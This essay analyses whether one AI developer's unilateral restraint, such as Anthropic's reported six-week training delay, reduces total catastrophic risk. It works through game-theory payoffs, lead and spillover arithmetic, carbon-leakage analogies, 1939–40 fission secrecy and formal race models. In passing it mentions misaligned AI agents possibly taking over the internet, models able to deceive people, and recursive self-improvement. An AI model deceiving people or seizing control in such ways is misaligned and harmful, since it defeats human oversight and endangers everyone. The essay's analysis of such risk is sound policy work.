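# Whether One Developer's Unilateral Restraint Can Reduce the Risk from a Dangerous Technology

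## What unilateral restraint is and how its effect on risk is judged

According to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), the AI company Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. No rival had promised to do the same, so the delay might reduce the total risk from AI or might only help another company take the lead.

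Unilateral restraint means holding back from developing, using or releasing a technology without any promise from rivals to do the same. During the Cold War, governments had to consider whether it would work for nuclear weapons, and the same question arises whenever one country cuts its carbon emissions and its neighbours do not. In AI, the question mainly concerns the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at a given time and the few developers that build them.

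### Forms of restraint

A developer can hold back at several points between the plan for a model and its sale to the public. It can:

- decide not to train the model at all, so that nobody can steal it, misuse it or lose control of it (though a rival may build something similar)
- train it later, usually by postponing pretraining, the first and most compute-intensive stage, which pushes back every later stage unless the developer makes up the time
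- train it but keep its own staff from using it, or from using it for certain work. Anthropic, for example, will wait 14 days before it uses a new model in research on future models, as Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports
- use it internally but not release it, which keeps it from most misusers but leaves the risks of theft and loss of control, and lets the model speed up the developer's own research
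- release it only to a few customers, such as firms that can use it to repair their software
- keep research results unpublished.

Withholding research methods can matter as much as withholding a model. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years. Published methods can shorten that time. Progress that rivals make by learning from or copying the leader's work is called spillover.

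### Unilateral, conditional and reciprocated restraint

Restraint is conditional when a developer holds back only if, or only while, named rivals do too. It is reciprocated when rivals match it without having promised to. A common rule, by contrast, binds every developer at once. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The signatories say that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone.

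A developer may also make its restraint depend on something other than its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he believes AI can be built safely, and that his company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is a promise of unilateral restraint because it depends only on the danger, not on what others do. He also calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. The request is fair because the answer would show whether he objects only to stopping alone or would also object to a common rule, as someone would who thought the benefits of AI too great to postpone.

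The effect of restraint also depends on how long it lasts. Carlsmith distinguishes between "burning a lead" and "dropping out of the race". A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next, and a developer burns it by slowing down to work on safety without falling behind. The length of the lead limits how long it can do this. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei saying that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. A six-week delay would therefore use up more than half of a two-month lead over an American rival, but a quarter or less of the lead over China.

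A developer that drops out accepts that it will fall behind. Carlsmith lists several reasons it might drop out anyway. It may think the risks of continuing are too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will. It may hope to ease the pressure on others to race, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. After dropping out, it can still publish safety research for the remaining developers to use.

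### Why safety work needs time

Carlsmith holds that safe AI development requires progress in making systems safe, the ability to evaluate how risky they are, and capability restraint, his term for slowing or steering the growth of AI's abilities. Restraint is needed, he argues, because safety progress takes time. At each stage of development, people must learn enough to make the next generation of systems safe before it arrives. If they don't, they fail, and in the worst case humanity does not survive. AI systems may take over much of the research on alignment (getting AI to act as people intend), but the result still depends on how long those systems have to work.

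How much time is enough depends on what it is used for. Carlsmith puts most of his hope in automated alignment research, for which a few extra years could be very valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), whose proposal he discusses, would use the time to raise human intelligence first, and Carlsmith expects the biological versions of that plan to take more than a decade. No frontier developer has a lead that long, so the plan needs a rule that applies to all developers.

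Carlsmith also prefers a standard that applies again at each new level of capability, with a real possibility of meeting it and continuing. He doubts that people should think of restraint as a single pause after which the race resumes as before. A lone developer can adopt such a standard without negotiating with anyone or risking the concentration of power that international enforcement might bring. But the developers who stay in the race still pose the risks that the lone developer wanted to avoid, so he thinks individual restraint can easily prove inadequate.

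### The standard of judgement

The test of unilateral restraint is the change in total risk from all developers, compared with what would have happened otherwise. The restrained developer's own share is a poor guide because its rivals may respond. A hazard is the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe may occur, given that it has not yet occurred, and hazards from separate sources add up. Suppose that three developers create hazards of 2%, 3% and 5% a year, for a total of 10%. If the first developer stops, its own hazard falls to zero, but its rivals may then hire its staff, win its customers and work faster. The total falls to 9% if this adds one percentage point to their combined hazard, but rises to 11% if it adds three.

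The part of a restrained developer's activity that rivals take over is called replacement, or leakage in the economics of climate policy. Rivals may also follow the developer's example and become more careful. If *a* is the hazard the developer removes, *r* the hazard rivals add in response and *f* the hazard they remove by following the example, restraint lowers the total hazard whenever *a* + *f* is greater than *r*. Most disagreement about unilateral restraint is over the sizes of *r* and *f*, which nobody can observe directly because that would require seeing what rivals would have done if the developer had carried on.

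Amodei applies a similar test with a different baseline when he writes that a responsible company could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it did not exist. Passing this test does not settle whether the company should hold back, because it might make the world safer by existing and safer still by slowing down. Amodei concedes that a company at the front has more influence in moving others towards better practices but also accelerates the field. Thezvi replies that rivals then copy the speed as well as the safety practices, which does more harm than good if the practices are inadequate.

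Delay also carries risks, because people remain exposed to other dangers that safe AI might reduce. Carlsmith considers an idealised case in which every developer slows down. He puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. Bostrom (2026), who counts only the interests of people now alive, favours much shorter delays, of a few years at most. On either view, delay by a single developer is harder to justify, because it reduces risk less when others carry on.

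### Three games

Game theory helps show why people who accept the same standard disagree about the result. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence, and the same arithmetic applies to two companies, A and B. Each side believes there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it wins and a 60% chance if its rival wins.

To turn these chances into payoffs, suppose for illustration that each player values extinction at 0, a future it shapes itself at 100, a future its rival shapes at 60, and a future they share at 80. Pressing on alone then has an expected payoff of 50, and holding back alone has one of 24. If both press on with equal chances of winning, each has an expected payoff of 37. In the tables below, A's payoff comes first.

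In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two suspects does better by informing on the other, but both do better if both keep silent than if both inform. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if a shared slowdown helps only a little, leaving, say, a 45% chance of extinction.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 44, 44 | 24, 50 |
| A presses on | 50, 24 | 37, 37 |

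A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other does. In this game, the best response is always to continue development. If A stops alone, B has no reason to follow, and A's payoff drops from 37 to 24. A also estimates that the chance of extinction rises from 55% to 60%, because B, which it trusts less than itself, now wins. B estimates that the chance falls to 50%. These estimates cannot both be right, and a developer has an obvious motive to believe that it is the safest.

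In a stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Carlsmith argues that AI development may resemble a stag hunt. In his example, a shared slowdown cuts the chance of extinction to 10%.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 72, 72 | 24, 37 + 13 |
| A presses on | 50, 24 | 37, 37 |

In the top right-hand cell, B's payoff of 50 is the 37 it would expect from a race plus the 13 it gains when A drops out. B would get 72 by holding back too. Each player's best response is now to do whatever the other does, so if A holds back first and B sees and believes this, both can move from 37 to 72. If B races anyway, A loses as much as in the prisoner's dilemma. When the two must choose at the same time, A should hold back if it thinks B is more than about 37% likely to do the same. This is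 why Carlsmith warns that predictions can be self-fulfilling. Developers that assume their rivals will race have reason to race too.

In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each wants the other to swerve. The race between two developers resembles chicken if it is far more dangerous for both to press on than for only one to do so. Suppose the chance of extinction is again 45% if both slow down, but 80% if both press on.

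| Chicken | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 44, 44 | 24, 50 |
| A presses on | 50, 24 | 16, 16 |

If B is going to press on, A now does better to hold back. A estimates that its restraint alone would cut the chance of extinction from 80% to 60%. The drawback is that B takes the lead, and if B expects A to give way, it has good reason to press on.

Whether developers are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma is partly a question of fact. With the values used here, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma once the risk that remains under a shared slowdown exceeds 37.5%, so the answer depends on how much the extra time would reduce the risk. Axios calls the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down but whoever slows alone risks defeat, but both conditions also hold in a stag hunt. Telling the two apart requires knowing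 what a company would do if it were sure its rivals had slowed down. A company's public support for common rules does not reveal this, since players in either game would welcome them. Carlsmith adds that some developers may not believe in the danger. Such developers would continue whatever others did and would not want a shared slowdown, so they fit neither game.

### The main positions

People who disagree about unilateral restraint mostly hold one or more of the following views:

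- A lone stop is futile, because the developers that carry on can still cause the catastrophe; Amodei himself says that self-regulation is not enough, since a single company that does not comply could endanger the public, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.
- A lone stop is harmful, because it gives the lead to someone worse, a fear that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, expresses when he writes that not building AI may simply place it in the hands of authoritarian powers.
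- Restraint buys time, even if only as much as the developer's lead allows, and safety researchers can use it.
- Restraint moves others, because rivals, employees, customers and governments respond to an example.
- Restraint is owed whatever its effects, because a developer must not itself take a serious risk of killing everyone, even if a rival will take the same risk in its place.

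## What one developer's stop removes, and what rivals replace

A developer that stops work on a new model prevents the accidents and misuse that the model would have caused. If rivals carry on as before, total risk falls, but how far depends on what the developer has stopped. Anthropic's delay applies only to pretraining of its next generation of models. Its existing models stay on sale, so any risks from them remain.

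A delay also reduces risk less than a cancellation. Suppose the next model would add a hazard of 2% a year. Starting it six weeks late gives a one-time reduction of 2% × 6/52, or about 0.23 percentage points. Safety work done during the delay can reduce risk more. If it cuts the model's hazard from 2% to 1.8% a year, the reduction is 0.2 points in every year of use.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic intends to use the delay to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Anthropic will extend the delay past January if it is not satisfied with its progress. According to Nolan, dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams that train and run the models, have already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are following.

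### The arithmetic of delay

A stop may also postpone when anyone reaches a dangerous level of capability. Let *L* be the leader's lead over the next developer and *d* the length of the leader's pause. The pause can also delay the follower, which has less to copy. Let the spillover *s* be that delay as a fraction of *d*.

Without a pause, the leader arrives at time 0 and the follower at time *L*. With a pause, the leader arrives at *d* and the follower at *L* + *s*·*d*. The first arrival therefore moves by the smaller of *d* and *L* + *s*·*d*. The table shows the results for a two-month lead.

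| Pause (months) | Spillover | Leader arrives | Follower arrives | First arrival moves by | Who is ahead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | leader, by 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.75 | 1.5 | leader, by 1.25 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | follower, by 4 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | follower, by 1 |

The leader stays in front as long as *d* is less than *L*/(1 − *s*), which is two months without spillover and four months if *s* is 0.5. Beyond that point, a longer pause delays the first arrival only through spillover. The formula cannot hold for a very long pause, because it gives a delay that grows without limit, while the follower would eventually get there by its own efforts.

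All this applies only to the leader. If a developer in second place pauses, that does not change when the technology first arrives, except to the extent that the leader was learning from that developer. Outsiders often cannot tell which developer is ahead, because the most capable models may be unreleased.

The pause should also be measured by the delay in capability, which may be shorter than the delay in a training run. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in the notes to his November essay that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. If that research made up two of the six weeks, *d* would be about one month.

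The formula leaves out who arrives first and what safety work people do in the meantime. Suppose, as in the games described earlier, that the chance of catastrophe is 10 percentage points higher if the follower arrives first. A six-month pause with a spillover of 0.5 delays the first arrival by five months, so it reduces risk only if safety work lowers that chance by more than two points in each month of delay. Without spillover the delay is two months, and safety work must lower the chance by more than five points a month. The follower must also be able to use the safety work, so a developer that expects to fall behind has a strong reason to publish what it learns about safety.

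### How long current leads are

Amodei's November estimate of the gaps between developers gives some idea of *L*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he puts the usual gap between American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese developers at up to six to 12 months. If "a few" means three, the leading company can delay the first arrival by at most three months on its own, plus whatever spillover adds. The longer lead over China becomes useful only if all the American developers near the frontier hold back together, because otherwise another American company would arrive first.

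These figures are rough, and he has an interest in them, since a short lead makes a six-week delay look like a larger sacrifice. He has described a longer lead elsewhere. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes him as writing in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

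The size of the lead over China is also disputed. Thezvi thinks it is larger than Amodei suggests, and doubts that Chinese developers would push the frontier much further if they reached it. In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power but Chinese laboratories' models are not far behind in intelligence. Both views could be right if Chinese developers keep up partly by copying, which takes less computing power than going first. In that case they would slow down once there was nothing left to copy.

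Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matter more for misuse. In October 2025 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that they were about three months behind the most capable models on average. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put the gap at four to eight months. Both estimates are about a year old, and the gap may differ for a particular dangerous skill. If they are still roughly right, a developer that withholds a model to prevent misuse gains well under a year before people can download a model of similar ability and strip out its safeguards. That delay may be long enough to repair vulnerable software, but is unlikely to be long enough to build new defences against biological weapons.

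### The case against stopping alone

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, argues that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a coordinated pause. A lone pause would change which developer leads without starting the wider deliberation that is needed. If a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up, everyone could be less safe. Anthropic therefore expected to slow down or pause if it could verify that other developers at or near the frontier were doing so too. The delay in November went further because it did not depend on rivals.

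A lone pause changes which developer is the front-runner only if it lasts longer than *L*/(1 − *s*), so the argument is strongest against long pauses. Its strength also depends on how much more dangerous the new front-runner would be, which Anthropic does not estimate.

The next developer may be less careful. A developer that stops because of the danger is likely to be among the most worried, which leaves the less worried in the race. In a May 2025 comment on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett argues that AI companies do not face a classic coordination problem, because extinction would kill their own engineers and investors along with everyone else. In his view, they race because they disagree about the size of the risks and benefits. If he is right, the lead passes to a developer that estimates the risk to be lower and so has less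 reason to take precautions.

In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that a lone pause can do harm even if the leader stays in front. If the United States slows down, its lead over China shrinks, which leaves it with less slack and less ability "to pause when it counts". He therefore opposes early unilateral pauses, though he supports international agreements. His argument is about countries, but it also applies to companies.

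The arithmetic above supports his claim for short pauses. After a pause, the lead is *L* − (1 − *s*)·*d*, so it shrinks unless spillover is complete. If there is no spillover, a leader two months ahead that pauses for six weeks keeps a lead of only two weeks. If a more important reason to pause then comes up, it can pause for little time before losing its lead.

A commenter called Larks gives three ways in which Shulman's argument could fail:

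- The country that carries on may gain a commanding lead, with more slack than anyone had before.
- It may feel less need to hurry and pause as well.
- It may slow down because it was relying on copied models and smuggled chips from the leader.

Shulman thinks a commanding lead or a matching pause is possible but less likely than a tighter race. He accepts that a follower with less to copy would slow down somewhat, but he still expects the gap to close. He adds that the slowdown tends to come early, when it matters less.

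The length of the pause explains part of this disagreement. The race is tightest when the pause exactly uses up the lead. A six-month pause without spillover turns the leader's two-month lead into a four-month lead for the follower. The follower would then have time to be careful, but its lead doesn't guarantee that it will be. Larks also suggests imagining that China credibly paused alone, and asking which reasons to welcome this would also apply to a pause by the United States. An American who would welcome only the Chinese pause presumably trusts the United States to use a lead well, and their argument has to depend mostly on that trust.

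The strength of spillover is also disputed. Amodei concedes that a front-runner accelerates the field, which suggests that spillover is considerable. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and that some of them say the company has pushed the whole industry closer to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. If the leader speeds up its rivals this much, its stop should slow them substantially.

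If a leading developer greatly accelerates its rivals, its stopping should slow them noticeably, unless they depend mainly on methods and models it has already released. A stop cannot take these back, but it can prevent the next ones from spreading. It may also slow rivals by warning the public and governments.

### Replacement and leakage

The analysis so far has assumed that rivals' effort stays the same. In practice, rivals may take over the staff, investors, customers and chip orders that a developer leaves behind when it stops. Climate economists call a similar effect leakage, and measure it as the rise in other countries' emissions divided by the cut that one country has made.

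Michael Hoel's *Global Environmental Problems* (1991) analyses how one country's unilateral cut in emissions affects how much others choose to emit. In its model, each country emits up to the point where the benefit of one more tonne equals the damage it suffers from that tonne. When the first country cuts its emissions, an extra tonne does less damage to the second, which therefore emits more. Let *m* be the rate at which the second country's damage from an extra tonne rises with total emissions, and *b* the rate at which its benefit from an extra tonne falls as it emits more. The second country then undoes a share *m*/(*m* + *b*) of the cut, which is half if the two rates are equal. The share is always less than one, so total emissions still fall.

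But Hoel also found that when countries go on to negotiate, a country's earlier commitment to cut emissions can leave total emissions higher than if it had waited, because the commitment changes its bargaining position. Developers that hope for a common rule on AI have to consider the same possibility.

Leakage happens in other ways too. A country that burns less fuel lowers the world price, so others burn more. Its factories also face higher costs and lose orders to factories abroad. Similarly, an AI developer that cancels its chip orders leaves more chips for its rivals, and one that stops releasing models may lose its customers to them.

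Most economic models put carbon leakage well below 100%. *The Role of Border Carbon Adjustment in Unilateral Climate Policy* (Böhringer, Balistreri and Rutherford, 2012) compared 12 models and found an average of 12% and a range of 5% to 19%. *Climate Change Policy, Market Structure, and Carbon Leakage* (Babiker, 2005) reported rates as high as 130% in a model where large producers have lower unit costs and industry can relocate. At that rate, a unilateral cut raises world emissions. AI may be closer to Babiker's case than most industries are, because a developer pays for training once and can then sell the model to any number of customers.

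Rivals' work may also be more dangerous than the work it replaces, just as a dirtier steelworks may take the orders of a cleaner one. Suppose rivals take over a fraction *x* of the restrained developer's activity, and each unit is *k* times as hazardous when they do it. If the stop removes a hazard of *a*, rivals add *x*·*k*·*a*. Ignoring any good example the developer sets, the stop raises the total hazard when *x*·*k* is greater than 1. If rivals take over 40% of the activity, their work must be more than 2.5 times as hazardous per unit for the stop to raise the total.

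Nobody has measured *x* for an AI developer, but Anthropic's delay gives some indications.

Anthropic has moved researchers to safety work and kept them on its payroll, so rivals have gained no staff from the move. Restraint may even help Anthropic recruit. Amodei writes that many employees joined because of a particular responsible practice, and that other companies took more interest in the practice when candidates gave it as their reason.

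The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, WPXI reports. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at that day's close, which obliged index funds to buy the shares, so the effect of the delay can't be isolated. The company's prospectus had warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

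Customers lose nothing today when a developer postpones pretraining, and Anthropic released new versions of two models on 9 November. Holding back finished models is more likely to send customers to rivals. Constantin reports that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers (automated filters for harmful requests), and that some launches are late.

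Replacement has probably been small so far, but this is weak evidence of how much rivals would replace during a longer stop. A company that sold no new models for a year would find it much harder to pay its researchers or keep its chips. A developer can limit replacement by keeping its staff and computing power and using them for safety research for as long as it can afford to.

### The surgical pause

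A leader that can pause for only a few months needs to time the pause well. In a surgical pause, the leader continues development until AI is close to a dangerous level, then uses its lead to work on safety before the next developer catches up. This avoids much of the harm that Shulman describes, because the leader does not use up its lead early. It also lets researchers study models that closely resemble the dangerous ones.

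Amodei gave a similar reason in September 2026 for changing his mind about slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about how to build AI well, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But a year or two is several times longer than the lead he attributes to any American company. His argument therefore supports a coordinated slowdown, and supports a lone pause only to the extent that a few weeks or months would also be useful.

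A late pause may hold back more capability than an early one of the same length. According to Anthropic, the length of the tasks that AI can complete reliably now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Six weeks of progress makes these tasks about 16% longer at the older rate and about 30% longer at the newer one. The follower also makes more progress while the leader waits if the pause comes later.

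It is hard to know when the critical moment has come. Several warning signs had already appeared by November 2026. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, and Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a large improvement in its Gemini models. Amodei had warned in September that within six to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

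None of these signs shows whether the moment has arrived or already passed. Anthropic concedes that people may be unable to build and verify the tools needed to tell which course AI development is on. A company that earns money by continuing will also be tempted to decide that the critical moment is still some way off. It could guard against this by fixing in advance what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic lists these as requirements for a credible coordinated pause, and a developer pausing alone needs them for the same reasons.

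A surgical pause has a drawback even if the timing is right. The leader must keep its lead until the pause, and doing so may speed up everyone else. If this brings the dangerous level three months closer and the leader then pauses for two months, the world has one month less than it would have had otherwise. The plan is still worthwhile if two months of research on the later models achieve more than three months on the earlier ones. But if rivals overtake the leader before the critical moment, it has sped up the race and has no lead to use for a pause.

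### Secrecy in fission research, 1939–40

Physicists faced a similar problem shortly before the Second World War, when they had to decide whether to publish their work on nuclear fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that a chain reaction might be possible if a uranium nucleus released more than one neutron when it split. In February 1939 he wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, warning that a chain reaction could lead to bombs and raising the possibility of withholding results.

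Joliot's group still published evidence of the extra neutrons in March. Szilard and his colleagues appealed to Paris again and offered to hold back their own papers if others agreed. Joliot refused in early April. The physicists at Columbia University in New York then published too, since their silence would no longer keep anything secret. On 22 April Joliot's group published an estimate of 3.5 neutrons per fission, which was too high but encouraging to anyone who wanted a chain reaction. Two days later, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German military authorities about the possibility of a nuclear explosive.

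A second attempt had more success. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. In spring 1940 Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson, at Columbia, found that very pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be promising. Szilard urged Fermi not to publish the measurement, and Fermi reluctantly agreed.

In Germany, Walther Bothe measured how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons and concluded by early 1941 that it absorbed too many to sustain a chain reaction. His sample was probably impure, and even a trace of boron absorbs many neutrons. The German programme relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from one plant in Norway. Norwegian saboteurs trained in Britain damaged the plant in 1943, and Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

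The evidence does not show that withholding Fermi's graphite measurement stopped the German bomb. The historian Mark Walker, in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), points to the German army's judgement that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much. German officials also decided in 1942 against an industrial effort on the scale of the American one. Fermi's result might have led them to reconsider graphite, but it would not have supplied the money or the factories.

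The first attempt at secrecy failed because several laboratories could make the same discovery, and any one of them could reveal it. The graphite measurement was easier to keep secret because the Columbia group had the correct result and the German group had got it wrong. Likewise, an AI developer's silence protects a research method only until a rival finds it independently. Fermi and Szilard kept working while they kept quiet, so they withheld help from a rival without giving up any of their lead. But their silence did nothing to reduce the danger from the bomb their own side went on to build.

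## How rivals respond: what the game models show

When one developer holds back, its rivals may change how fast and how carefully they work, as well as taking over its staff and customers. A rival may slow down because it can now win without hurrying, and because a company that expects to win has more to lose in a catastrophe. It may instead speed up because, with fewer competitors left, each month it saves raises its chance of winning by more.

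The game models below show how these forces combine under stated assumptions. None of them uses data on how AI developers have responded to one another, so their numbers are illustrations rather than forecasts.

### Precautions in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several rival teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

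Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster. Balancing these effects, each team chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1, which is complete safety. If μ and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 80% for five. If *e* is 0.5 instead, the chance is zero for two teams, 33% for three and 60%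 for five.

When a developer drops out, the danger usually falls, because each remaining team is more likely to win and so more likely to suffer from its own carelessness. Dropping out can raise the danger, however, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is more likely to win when it has fewer rivals.

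If everyone knows everyone's capability, it also matters which team drops out. The most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. With three teams, and μ and *e* equal to 1, the average lead is 0.25 and the chance of disaster is 75%. Armstrong and colleagues do not work out what happens when a particular team leaves, but it follows from their formula:

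- If the second team leaves, the leader's average lead over the next team doubles to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50%.
- If the leader leaves, the second team takes over with an average lead of 0.25, and the chance of disaster stays at 75%.

Although a pause by the leader would delay the technology more, in the game models a withdrawal by the runner-up does more good because it reduces the competitive pressure on the leader.

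All the teams in this model have the same attitude to risk, so it cannot represent a careful developer that leaves the race to careless ones. Each team also chooses its precautions once and cannot react to what the others do.

### Speed, shared danger and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models rivals that choose how fast to go. Three AI labs are in what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. It always uses 5% for safety research and the rest to serve customers. If the share used to improve capabilities is 50%, the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

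Faster research is more dangerous because it leaves people less time to learn about safety before each new level of capability arrives. The total hazard is the sum of the three labs' hazards, and each lab contributes a third when all go at the same speed. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future profits of all three, so a lab that speeds up bears only a third of the damage it risks, and its rivals bear the rest.

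Each lab keeps a stake, *B*, as long as there is no catastrophe, and can also win a commercial prize, Π, which Gan sets at three times the stake. A head start improves a lab's odds of winning but does not guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time.

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough hazard. Gan works out how much is enough in three steps:

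1. Let *V* be the fall in cumulative hazard (the hazard added up over the takeoff period) when all *N* labs take a month longer. If only one lab takes a month longer, cumulative hazard falls by *V*/*N*.
2. The delay costs that lab *r*, the monthly rate at which it discounts future profits. It also costs the lab κ(*N* − 1)π/*N* in lost chances of winning, where κ measures how much a month's head start matters and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.
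3. The lab accepts the delay if *V*/*N* is at least as large as these two costs together. Multiplying by *N* gives the racing hurdle, *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

With three labs, Gan uses an *r* of 0.25% a month, a κ of 7.5% a month and a π of 0.5. The racing hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, all the labs slow down together, so their odds of winning don't change, the whole fall in hazard counts, and the hurdle is only *r*, or 0.25% a month. A racing lab will therefore accept a month of delay only if the delay removes 33 times as much hazard as it would have to under a common rule.

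In the model, racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule, they spend 0.06%, the takeoff period lasts 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 6%.

The prize accounts for most of the racing hurdle, but this is not independent evidence that prizes drive the race, because Gan did not measure κ. Gan assumed that racing labs would choose a research share of 50%, then set κ to the value that produces that share.

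### When one of three labs holds back

In the climate model discussed earlier, when one country cuts its emissions, an extra tonne does less harm to other countries, so they emit more. In Gan's model, by contrast, a given addition to cumulative hazard reduces a lab's expected profits by the same proportion however much hazard there already is, so one lab reducing the danger gives the others no reason to be less careful.

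Rivals respond only because their chances of winning have changed. If one of three equal labs falls behind, each of the others' chance of winning rises from 33% towards 50%. A head start raises a lab's chances most when they are near 50%, so each month saved now helps a rival more. But each rival also expects a larger reward if there is no catastrophe, so it has more to lose from one.

The size of the prize determines which effect is stronger. Gan shows that, when *N* labs start level, a small cut by one makes its rivals slow down if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is 0, so the rival slows down however small the prize is. The threshold rises to 3 with three labs and 8 with four. Gan's own ratio is 3, so with three labs a small cut produces no response.

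But if one of three labs makes a cut so large that it has no chance of winning, the same formula implies that its rivals gain less from speed whenever the prize is larger than the stake. Gan's ratio easily meets this condition. Gan calculates the results for three sizes of cut, starting from a race in which every lab spends 50% on research and the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if all three made the same cut | Share of the common rule's benefit |
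|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |

In the last row, the restrained lab almost stops. Its rivals slow down, but only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points. A common rule at the same research share would lower it by 69 points.

The restrained lab's own cut in research accounts for about 14 of the 18 points, and its rivals' slowdown accounts for about four. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*), where *H* is the cumulative hazard, so a probability of 75% corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. Each lab contributes 0.46 of this. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% and its rivals stay at 50%, *H* falls to about 0.94 and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 61%.

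This depends heavily on the assumption that each lab contributes a third of the hazard. A developer that stops because it is worried may have been more careful than its rivals. If it contributed only a tenth of the hazard and its rivals did not respond, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 71%.

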